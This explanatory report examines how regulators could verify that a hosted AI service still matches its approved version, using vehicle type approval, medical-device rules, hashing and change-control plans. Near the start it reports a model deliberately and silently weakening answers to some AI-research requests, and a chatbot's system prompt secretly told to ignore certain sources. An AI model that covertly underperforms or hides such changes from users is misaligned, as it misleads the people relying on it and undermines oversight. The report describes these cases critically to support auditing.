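# Checking that an AI system in service still matches the version that was approved

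## What is approved, and how a system in service comes to differ from it

In many countries a regulator must approve certain products before anyone may sell them. Some of these products now contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that reads medical scans or keeps a car in its lane. The regulator, or a testing body it has designated, bases its decision on an examination of one particular system, the approved version. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it into service, can usually keep changing the system after approval. This is easiest with a hosted model, which runs on the servers of the provider or a reseller and is reached by customers over a network. The provider can alter such a model within minutes without touching anything the customer owns. A change that the provider tells neither users nor regulators about is called a silent update.

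Approving a system is a separate job from checking that the system in service still matches the approved version. Vehicle and medical device regulators have long experience with such checks, mostly on products that change slowly. An AI service has more parts that can change, and its provider may change several of them in a month.

### The parts of a deployed system

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to assign a probability to every possible next token. The text the user reads also depends on many things besides the weights.

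| Part | What it does | How it can change under the same name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The provider trains the model further, or attaches the name to a newer model |
| Numerical format | Sets how precisely the server stores each weight, for instance in 16 bits or 8 | The provider adopts a coarser format (quantisation) to save memory and money |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's text | An employee edits a few lines of text |
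| Sampling and effort settings | Govern how the software picks a token from the probabilities, and how long the model reasons before it answers | The provider changes a default |
| Serving and application software | Runs the model on a given chip and assembles the conversation that the model receives | An engineer updates a compiler or a cache, or moves the model to other chips |
| Routing | Decides which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request | A load-balancing change sends requests elsewhere |
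| Filters | Block or alter certain inputs and outputs | The provider adds a filter or moves its threshold |
| Tools and retrieved data | Supply search results, documents and calculations | A database or website changes, with no action by the provider |

Skelton (2026), in *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference*, gives a similar list. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer dated model names so that customers can stay with one snapshot, but Skelton points out that Anthropic's safety layer and the prompts its platform adds can change around a dated model. Customers who use the undated name get the current version, which is how OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached them. Skelton writes for DigitalOcean, a company that sells hosting, and some of the complaints in the article rest on users' impressions. However, OpenAI's own safety documents also show that a model can change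 while its name stays the same. On 6 August 2026, the company put a new model into ChatGPT as "GPT-5.6 Sol" while its coding tool, Codex, went on using the July model of the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two only by month of release. The company had already warned in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that the comparison scores for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ from previously published scores.

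Filters are a further difficulty because they can leave most requests unaffected. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without notifying users. An auditor who sent only everyday questions would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, which visibly passed the user to a less powerful model. On 11 June, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

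### Four documented cases

In one case the mismatch existed before release. On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version" but did not emphasize the difference. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd, and revised its rules for submissions. A leaderboard has no legal force, but an approval scheme has the same weakness if the provider chooses which version is tested.

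xAI's chatbot Grok changed through its system prompt. In February 2025 users found an instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without permission. On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody altered the prompt again, and Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to xAI, this change had bypassed the company's code review. The company began publishing Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Neither edit touched the weights, so an inspector who compared only the weights would have found a perfect match on both occasions.

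Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 came from faults in the machinery around its models. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traced it to three causes that overlapped in time:

- From 5 August the routing software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and on 31 August the share peaked at 16%.
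- From 25 August a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes lost the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers, who thought the cause was gone, removed it.

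According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company added another model to the list of those affected as late as 12 September. The last repairs reached all servers on 18 September. Anthropic's benchmarks had not detected the problems users were complaining about, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

The routing fault also affected users very unevenly. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud the fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests for Sonnet 4, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests tended to go there too. An auditor with a single account could therefore have met the fault repeatedly or missed it entirely, and an auditor testing through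 Amazon or Google would very probably have missed it.

The best-documented case of 2026 again concerns Claude Code. After a month of complaints, Anthropic identified three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It told users about this in the product, but most of them kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep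 its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and it removed the line four days later.

That makes six changes to one product in under seven weeks, counting the reversals and the repair, and the company launched a new model in the same period. Human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Many employees were not running the exact build that the public had. Weeks of testing had shown no loss from the prompt line, and the 3% drop appeared only in one of a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Direct access to the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) was unaffected throughout, so testing through the API would not have revealed the problems.

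Users found Grok's February instruction themselves, but in the other incidents that arose in service, they noticed symptoms and the provider traced the cause. These cases show that any layer, from the prompt to the compiler, can change. They do not show how common such changes are across the industry, because they come disproportionately from companies that write up their failures. Outside researchers have also found statistical signs that some hosted models differ from the versions their sellers name.

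### Three meanings of "match"

A regulator who asks whether a system still matches the approved version may want to know any of three things.

A system in service can match the approved version by having the same files, meaning that every component is bit for bit identical to the one the regulator examined. An inspector can check this by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from files. In practice, a file's hash changes if any bit of the file changes. The comparison gives a yes or no answer, but somebody needs access to the files to make it.

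A system in service has the same behaviour as the approved version if it responds to the same inputs in the same way. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so two answers from an unchanged system can differ, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the approved version gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the system in service. The two match if the distance between *p* and *q* stays below a chosen tolerance for every *x* in a chosen set of inputs. The result depends on both the tolerance and the inputs chosen. Anthropic's prompt line, for example, passed one set of evaluations and failed another.

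**Continued compliance** means that the system still meets the requirements it met at approval, such as a minimum accuracy on the patients it is intended for. Compliance depends on the patients as well as the software.

Anthropic's compiler fault shows that a service's answers can vary even when its files stay the same. If a regulator had approved the service while the fault was present and taken a hash of every file, the hashes would have matched from then on. But the same prompt could still have worked once and failed the next time, because the fault depended on such things as how many requests the server was processing together. Whether that also broke a requirement would depend on the use, since a wrong token is dangerous in a drug dose but a nuisance in a draft email.

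A system can also stop complying without being changed. If a hospital buys new scanners, a program with the same files, which would still give the same answer to any given image, may become less accurate on the images it now receives. Conversely, a security patch changes the files but may leave behaviour and compliance unchanged. A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of match it needs before it chooses a method of checking.

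### Which AI systems need approval

Most AI systems have no approved version in the legal sense. Those that do are mainly medical devices and vehicle functions, and the European Union (EU) is adding a wider class of systems.

Software with a medical purpose generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, or a certificate from an independent assessment body in the EU, unless it is classed as low-risk. Driving functions need approval as part of the vehicle in the EU and in other countries that apply United Nations (UN) vehicle regulations. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and do not need approval in advance.

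The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. An unplanned change large enough to count as a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. One group of high-risk systems is the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. Providers assess most of these themselves, without an outside body, so the closest thing to an approved version is the one described in the provider's own documentation. The other group is AI in products that already need independent assessment under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Vehicles come under Section B, which leaves them largely to vehicle law. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*,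 machinery has now moved to Section B too, and the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on the ground that technical standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products. A system already on the market by then will generally come under the high-risk duties only once its design changes significantly, so whether the duties apply at all to some systems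 will depend on evidence of change.

General-purpose models, including those behind the big chatbots, need no approval in the EU or the United States. Their EU providers must produce technical documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluate risks and report incidents. These duties already apply, and the omnibus did not defer them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, but they involve no certificate for a particular version. China comes closer to approval, since providers of public generative AI services there must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In the United States, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a 2026 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That approval applied to customers and created no reference version for checking the service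 later. For most chatbots, a check against an approved version is still a proposal, and the closest substitute for an approved version is the one the provider describes in its system card.

### How vehicle and medical device approval run

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) regulates vehicles through type approval, the official approval of a design, which covers every vehicle built to it. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state. A technical service, which is a laboratory or assessment body designated by the authority, does the testing, and the authority certifies the type if it meets the requirements. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, declaring that it matches the approved type and complies with the rules in force when it was built. The owner can use this certificate to register the vehicle. The approval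 authority must also make sure that products leaving the factory still match the type, a task known as conformity of production. Market surveillance authorities check vehicles already on sale or in use. The certificate covers the vehicle as built, and a separate UN regulation covers software that the manufacturer installs later.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer sends the FDA a description of the device, its intended use and the evidence that it works. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. New kinds of device and the riskiest ones go through fuller review. After authorisation, the manufacturer must run a quality system that the FDA can inspect, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It must also make a new submission before any change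 that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA authorised a plan for that change along with the device. In the EU, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical file, issues a certificate and returns for regular audits. The manufacturer must also carry out post-market surveillance, which means continually collecting and reviewing evidence on how the device performs in use, and tell the notified body about significant changes before making them.

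## Recording exactly what was approved

An inspector checking whether a service still matches its approved version needs a description of that version that the provider cannot quietly revise. An older US defence rule for ordinary software, in STIG Viewer's *DCSW-1 SW Baseline*, required an inventory of all software by maker, type and version, because unauthorised changes may be impossible to identify without a complete inventory. It also required a backup copy of the inventory, kept in a fire-rated container or at another site.

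The record must suit the kind of match the regulator cares about. To compare files, an inspector needs hashes of the approved files. To compare behaviour, the inspector needs a set of inputs and the approved version's answers to them. Somebody has to collect those answers at approval, because the provider of a hosted model may later retire that version, after which nobody can sample from it. To judge continued compliance, the inspector needs the requirements and the original test results.

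The record must also describe the system that the testers used. Meta got Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard score with a version it never released, and even a perfect record of the released files would not have shown this. A regulator can avoid this problem by hashing the tested copy on the day of the test.

### The vehicle information package

A car maker that applies for type approval submits an information folder describing the vehicle. Under Article 26 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text), the approval authority adds the test reports and any other documents that it or the technical service produced to form the information package. The package must have an index that lists every page, gives the format of each document and records all changes to the approval in date order. Article 28 requires the package to be attached to the uniquely numbered approval certificate.

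When something in the package changes, the manufacturer must tell the authority without delay. The authority then issues either new pages, each marked with the nature of the change and the date, or a consolidated version with a detailed description of the changes. It also updates the date in the index. These records let an inspector work out, years later, what the approval covered on a particular day.

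The package mainly describes a design, though, and more than one build of a program can fit the same description. Article 25 gives the authority access to any software and algorithms it considers necessary for its work, but neither Article 26 nor Article 28 requires a hash of them. A separate UN regulation fills that gap.

### One number for the approved software

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers vehicles that permit software updates. It introduced the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation No. 79, so the identifier for steering software is the R79SWIN. The manufacturer chooses the identifier, which represents all the software that matters for approval under that regulation, even if it is spread over several control units.

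Paragraph 7.1.2.3 requires the manufacturer to keep an auditable register for each number. The register must list all the relevant software before and after every update, with each program's version and "integrity validation data", meaning checksums or hashes. A neighbouring paragraph requires a record of the hardware and any relevant vehicle settings.

The number itself changes less often than the software does. Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1 the manufacturer must update it when a change to the software leads to an extension of the type approval or to a new one. Other changes leave it as it was. An invented steering system could have this history:

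| Build | Change | Effect on the approval | R79SWIN | Hash in the register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | None; this is the build that was tested | Original approval | 79-A | 5c1e… |
| 4.1 | Repair to the code that logs faults | None | 79-A | e07b… |
| 4.2 | Stronger steering assistance | Extension | 79-B | 91d4… |

An inspector who reads 79-A from a car learns which approval decision applies to it but cannot tell build 4.0 from build 4.1. Both may be legal. But if the manufacturer was wrong to think that the logging repair could not affect steering, the inspector could not tell from the number, nor could they detect a tampered build that still reports 79-A. To tell these builds apart, the inspector would need the register and a way to obtain the hash of the installed software.

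An AI model's name has the same weakness. OpenAI, for example, used "GPT-5.6 Sol" for two different models at once. A car maker must at least keep a register that distinguishes its builds. Such a register would matter much more than the number for a service that changes every few weeks, since dozens of builds could accumulate between approval decisions.

### The 2025 amendments and the dispute over extending them

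The original Regulation No. 156 allowed manufacturers not to store RXSWINs on the vehicle. Those that didn't had to declare the software versions to the approval authority instead, and renew the declaration whenever a version changed. In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body that adopts these rules, agreed a stricter text, the 01 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, records the adoption. The working group's draft terms of reference, in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026), describe RXSWINs as mandatory under the new series.

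The scope of the mandate is still under discussion. One interpretation, in a task-force paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, is that it requires a number for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned. The paper also proposes dropping the repeated declaration of software versions because manufacturers will declare them under each individual regulation.

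That depends on changing the individual regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) sets out a plan to amend 13 of them, including those on braking, steering, emergency braking and automated lane keeping. The form that announces an approval would give the software number and state whether that number is stored on the vehicle. Manufacturers would have to tell the technical service which hardware and software affect the performance being tested.

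The plan would also let a manufacturer obtain separate approvals for the software of registered cars and the software of new ones. This is useful when the rules or the hardware have changed. A three-year-old car may need a fix to its braking software but be unable to run the version in this year's cars. With separate approvals, the manufacturer could keep improving the old software without having to present it as the new version. An inspector would then have to establish which of the two software lines a car belongs to before looking up its number.

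The working party on automated vehicles discussed the plan in September 2026 but did not adopt it, and asked to see the amended text at its next session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, the amendments would remove the cybersecurity regulation from the plan and extend the rest of the plan to older versions of several regulations, under which manufacturers also hold approvals.

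In another UN working party in February 2026, the representative of OICA, the car makers' international association, doubted that putting RXSWIN provisions into each regulation would add anything, and warned of a circular reference with Regulation No. 156. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) adds that France, which had introduced the paper, asked the group to act in good time although there was no deadline. In earlier slides for the car maker Stellantis, however, Zastrow (2021) listed writing the number into the individual regulations as one of the steps towards updates for cars already on the road.

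OICA has a point about drafting. A steering regulation can confuse readers if it refers to the update regulation for a number that the update regulation defines by reference to the steering approval. But the entry on the form is useful to an inspector, who could start from the steering approval and find the software number there without first asking the manufacturer.

### Medical devices: a file and a two-part identifier

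In the EU, the counterpart of the information package for a medical device is the technical file. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires it to describe the device and its variants, the design, the risks and the test results, including the verification of any software. In the United States, manufacturers submit similar material to the FDA. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks for a history of the versions tested, ending with the one for release. If the released version differs from the tested one, the manufacturer must list the differences and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. If such a rule had applied to Meta's leaderboard entry, Meta would have had to document the substitution.

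Each device also has a unique device identifier (UDI) with two parts. The device identifier specifies the model. The production identifier adds a serial or batch number for a physical product, or the version for software.

In the EU, the manufacturer must assign software a new device identifier if a change affects its original performance, its safety, its intended use or the interpretation of data. The EU regulation's examples of such changes include new or modified algorithms and a new operating platform. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes and security patches, need only a new production identifier. In the United States, the manufacturer must assign a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model. But the FDA defines a version or model by specifications and performance "within limits set by the labeler", who is usually the manufacturer. Stand-alone software must also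 give its version number in the production identifier.

So the full UDI can distinguish builds that would share an RXSWIN. In the steering example, build 4.1 would have kept its device identifier and received a new production identifier. But the manufacturer assigns the UDI, and it has no mathematical connection to the files, so it stays the same if an engineer alters a hosted program without changing the version number. Software inside a larger device, such as a scanner, generally has no UDI of its own.

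### Hashing and signing a model

A hash recorded with the version label identifies the exact files the label refers to. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results, so nobody can realistically find a second file with the same hash as the approved one.

A model usually consists of many files, and an inspector also wants to know who issued them. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, deals with both. The chip maker NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for the models it publishes in its own catalogue. As NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes it, the procedure runs as follows:

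1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
2. A manifest lists the files with their hashes. The publisher can add other information, such as the version or details of the training.
3. The publisher signs the whole bundle with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
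4. Anyone who downloads the model computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the publisher's public certificate.

The check fails if someone has altered a weight or swapped a configuration file. A successful check shows that the files are intact and came from the key holder.

A valid NVIDIA signature does not show that a regulator approved the files. NVIDIA could sign a new version tomorrow with the same key, and that version would pass too. A regulator that wants to use signatures must therefore keep the manifest of the approved version, add its own signature and the date, and compare later manifests with that one. Otherwise an inspector would be checking the provider's new files against the provider's new manifest.

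### What a hash leaves out

A hash reacts to every change in a file, however trivial, and to nothing outside it. Both properties cause trouble with AI systems.

Suppose the regulator examined weights in a 16-bit format, and the provider later converts them to 8 bits. In a simple scheme with steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.3037 becomes 0.30. The new file is about half the size and has an entirely different hash. The model may answer almost exactly as before, or the rounding errors may add up to a noticeable loss on difficult questions. Comparing hashes would not show which had happened. The hash would also change if the provider split the weights into smaller files without changing any of the numbers.

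One remedy is to record the conversion as well. If the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can run it on the approved weights and compare the hash of the result with that of the file on the server. A match proves that the file on the server came from the approved weights. Testing is still needed to show whether the converted file behaves acceptably, preferably before approval, so that the record can cover both formats from the start.

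The opposite failure is more dangerous. An edit to the system prompt, like the one made to Grok's, changes the system but leaves the hash of the weights the same. The provider can catch such edits by also hashing the prompt, the filters and the serving software. This works for anything the provider stores as a file, but not well for a search index that changes all day or another company's service that the system calls over the internet.

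A recorded hash of the approved version does not show what a server is running. To check that, an inspector needs either access to the machine or remote attestation, which is a signed statement from hardware about the software it has loaded.

### An example of a release record

A release record lists every component and setting of the approved version, with a way to identify each. The example below is for an invented product, a hosted language model that reads doctors' referral letters and suggests how urgently a hospital should see each patient. Each line identifies its component by a hash, a permitted range of values, or only the provider's declaration.

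| Line | Component | Entry | How the record fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original weights | 14 files in 16-bit format | Hash |
| 2 | Weights on the servers | 8-bit copy of line 1, with the conversion program and its settings | Hash |
| 3 | Tokeniser and configuration | 6 files | Hash |
| 4 | System prompt | Template with blanks for the date and the hospital's name | Hash |
| 5 | Contents of the blanks | The current date; a name from the customer list | Permitted range |
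| 6 | Temperature, which controls randomness in picking tokens | 0 to 0.2 | Permitted range |
| 7 | Reasoning effort | High | Permitted range of one value |
| 8 | Serving and application software | One package, including compiler and cache | Hash |
| 9 | Chips | Two named models | Permitted range |
| 10 | Requests processed together | 1 to 32 | Permitted range |
| 11 | Output filter | Filter files and threshold | Hash |
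| 12 | Medical reference database | Editions from one named publisher, no more than 60 days old | Permitted range |
| 13 | Translation service | Supplier's name and the version number it gives | Declaration |
| 14 | Routing | All requests go to servers that match lines 2 to 11 | Declaration |
| 15 | Reference tests | 2,000 letters, the answers at approval and the scores | Hash |

An edit to the standing instructions would cause a mismatch with line 4, and a lower default effort, like the one Anthropic introduced in Claude Code in March 2026, would cause a mismatch with line 7. A check against line 8 would reveal a new compiler, but not a fault that the approved compiler already had. Line 10 is included because some faults, like the one in Anthropic's compiler, come and go with the load on the server.

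With ranges, the provider does not have to report every harmless variation, but the regulator has to test more. Lines 9 and 10 alone allow 64 combinations. Where EU vehicle law gives a range of test conditions, the technical service may choose any value within it, and the values must be random for later checks on production. A regulator could treat the ranges in a release record in the same way, so that a provider could not prepare for one favourable setting.

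Declarations are the weak part of the record. A supplier may decline to reveal what runs behind its translation service, so the hospital model's provider has nothing to hash. Routing rules are files that could be hashed, but a large service may change them several times a day to balance its load. The provider can instead declare what the rules must achieve and keep logs of where requests went. The logs would be more useful than the declaration for finding a routing fault like Anthropic's.

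The whole record can have its own hash, which changes whenever any line changes. A service could display this hash next to its approval number. An inspector could then use the number to find which approval decision applies, as with an RXSWIN, and the hash to identify the exact record, since one approval may cover several. The record will need regular amendments, because even a security patch to the serving software changes line 8, so it needs a dated index like the one in a vehicle's information package.

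The EU AI Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems includes the system's version, its relation to earlier versions and the versions of relevant software, but not hashes. Once the high-risk duties take effect, a provider could meet that part of the list with a version number it chose itself.

### Confidentiality and who holds the record

Providers will not want to hand over everything on the list. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a filter's exact rules would help people evade it. Regulation No. 156 addresses the same concern for vehicles by splitting the documents into two parts. The authority or its technical service receives the formal package and uses it as the basic reference for the approval. The manufacturer may keep further material but must open it for inspection at approval. Both parts must remain available for at least ten years after production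 of the vehicle type ends. If trade secrets are involved, the manufacturer must still provide enough for a proper check, and the authority must keep it confidential.

Hashes make it easier for a regulator to hold the record of an AI system while the provider keeps the weights. An inspector can later use the hashes in the record to confirm that the provider has produced the right files. If an entry contains only the hash of a temperature setting or a short prompt, an outsider can guess the content, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the content before hashing it, and giving the inspector the string along with the file.

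A provider that holds the only copy of the record could rewrite it after an incident. Depositing a signed and dated copy with the regulator prevents this at almost no cost. A working copy of the model is also easy enough to store, since NVIDIA's catalogue lists one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes, but the weights of a leading closed model would make a regulator's archive a target for thieves. An independent custodian, or sealed storage at the provider with the hash held by the regulator, may be safer. If nobody keeps a working copy, a later inspector can put the old questions to the system in service but can compare its answers only with those on line 15.

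Other regulators' access to the record also needs to be settled. EU vehicle authorities share certificates and their attachments with one another through a secure electronic system, but the register behind an RXSWIN stays with the manufacturer. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asks whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should see the register, since the current text appears to give access only to the approving authority. The same question would arise immediately for a hosted model, which can be on sale in dozens of countries on the day of its release.

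When Amazon or Google offers another company's model on its own cloud, the reseller may control the serving software, the chips and the routing, and the model's developer may not know every detail. A record from the developer alone would therefore leave lines 8, 9, 10 and 14 uncertain, so the regulator would need those entries from each reseller.

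## Deciding which updates need new approval

A provider that wants to change an approved system can only record the change, notify the regulator, repeat some of the tests first, or apply for approval again. For the invented hospital model that reads referral letters, the provider might only need to add a security patch for the serving software to the release record, but it might need to notify the regulator about a new supplier for the translation service. It should repeat the reference tests before moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. If the model is to start recommending treatment, the provider should apply for approval again, because nobody has examined the model for that purpose.

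It also matters who sorts the updates, since a provider in a hurry has a reason to pick the lightest treatment.

| System | Who sorts the update | What the decision starts from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle in the EU | The approval authority, after the manufacturer reports the change | The details recorded in the information package |
| Medical device in the United States | The manufacturer, whose reasoning the FDA can inspect later | The version the FDA last authorised |
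| Medical device in the EU | The notified body, after the manufacturer reports a planned change | The certificate and the technical file |
| High-risk AI system in the EU (duties not yet in force) | The provider, or the notified body if one issued a certificate | The initial conformity assessment |
| General-purpose model in the EU or California | The provider | The provider's own risk report or framework |

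### Vehicles: revision, extension or new approval

A car maker's duty to report changes to the information package comes from Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. It covers any change in the recorded details, so the car maker does not get to decide which ones are important. The authority chooses between three outcomes, two of which Article 34 defines:

- A revision is enough if the recorded details have changed but nobody needs to repeat an inspection or test.
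- An extension is necessary if the change calls for further inspections or tests, if information on the certificate itself changes, or if new legal requirements start to apply to the approved type. The authority issues an updated certificate with an extension number, the reason and the date.
- A new approval is necessary if the change is too great to count as an amendment of the old one.

The European Union defines a vehicle type as a group of vehicles that share at least a set of listed features. Changing one of those features therefore produces a different type, which needs its own approval.

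In the steering example, build 4.2 gave stronger assistance, so the technical service had to test the steering again and the authority granted an extension. Build 4.1 only repaired the code that logs faults. If the information package lists the software version, that repair leads to a revision. If the package only describes what the steering does, no recorded detail has changed and the car maker has nothing to report under Article 33. UN Regulation No. 156 partly closes this gap by requiring the manufacturer to assess, before each update, whether it affects an approved system, but this still leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer.

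An AI regulator that copied Article 33 would face the same trade-off. If the release record had been detailed, Anthropic's six changes to Claude Code in under seven weeks would have required six notices and six decisions for one product. With a vague record, the regulator would have avoided most of that work but learned little.

### Medical devices: questions for the manufacturer

US device law is designed for products that change little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the manufacturer needs to change it. A 510(k) device needs a new submission for a major change in its intended use or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is broader for the riskiest devices, which go through premarket approval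 (PMA). Any change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the application unless an exception applies.

The manufacturer applies the 510(k) test itself. In 2017 the FDA published guidance for this purpose, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, which takes the manufacturer through a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and goes ahead.
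2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification of the version the FDA last cleared? Again, the manufacturer documents it and goes ahead.
3. Does the change introduce or alter a risk that could cause significant harm and that the cleared version does not effectively control? If so, the change needs a new 510(k).
4. Does the change create or require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? If so, it needs a new 510(k).
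5. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, it needs a new 510(k).

The guidance also lists factors to consider for common kinds of software change. If a manufacturer's answers indicate that no new submission is needed, it keeps a written record of its reasoning and releases the update. The FDA may not see that record until its next inspection, and possibly not even then.

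If the provider of the referral model lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium to save time, the change should fail at question 5, because the model may now overlook an urgent case. Restoring the old default later would pass at question 2. The questions are less helpful when the provider misjudges the effect of a change. Anthropic had tested its 100-word prompt line for weeks without finding any loss, so a manufacturer with the same results could have answered "no" to question 5 in good faith and been wrong.

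In the EU, the notified body has more say in the decision. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer with a certificate for a device's technical documentation needs the body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The body decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The EU guidance MDCG 2020-3 has a more concrete test for a "significant change". A changed algorithm is significant, but a security patch or a harmless bug fix is not. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this guidance was written only for old certificates that remain valid during the transition to the current regulation. For other devices, manufacturers and notified bodies decide together which changes are significant.

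China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), sorts AI updates by cause. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it normally treats any change of algorithm as major and requires a submission. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Whether a difference is significant depends partly on the size of the test, so a manufacturer could avoid a submission by testing fewer patients. If it tests each version on a separate group of patients with the disease, a fall in sensitivity (the share of those patients that the model detects) from 92% to 90% will usually not be significant with 300 patients in each group, but almost certainly will be with 10,000.

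### What a predetermined change control plan contains

The usual procedures suit devices that change once a year better than models that their makers retrain every month. In December 2022 the US Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The agency reissued it in August 2025, and both editions recommend the same three parts for a plan.

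In the description of modifications, the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with a reason for each. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital will receive its own. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from other makes of scanner, running on an updated operating system or cloud service, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

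The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four parts:

- Data management covers the collection of new data and the separation of test data from training data. The developers must not have access to the test data.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change, and what prompts the manufacturer to retrain it.
- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all of which the manufacturer must fix in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and not release the update.
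- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them and how it will monitor the result.

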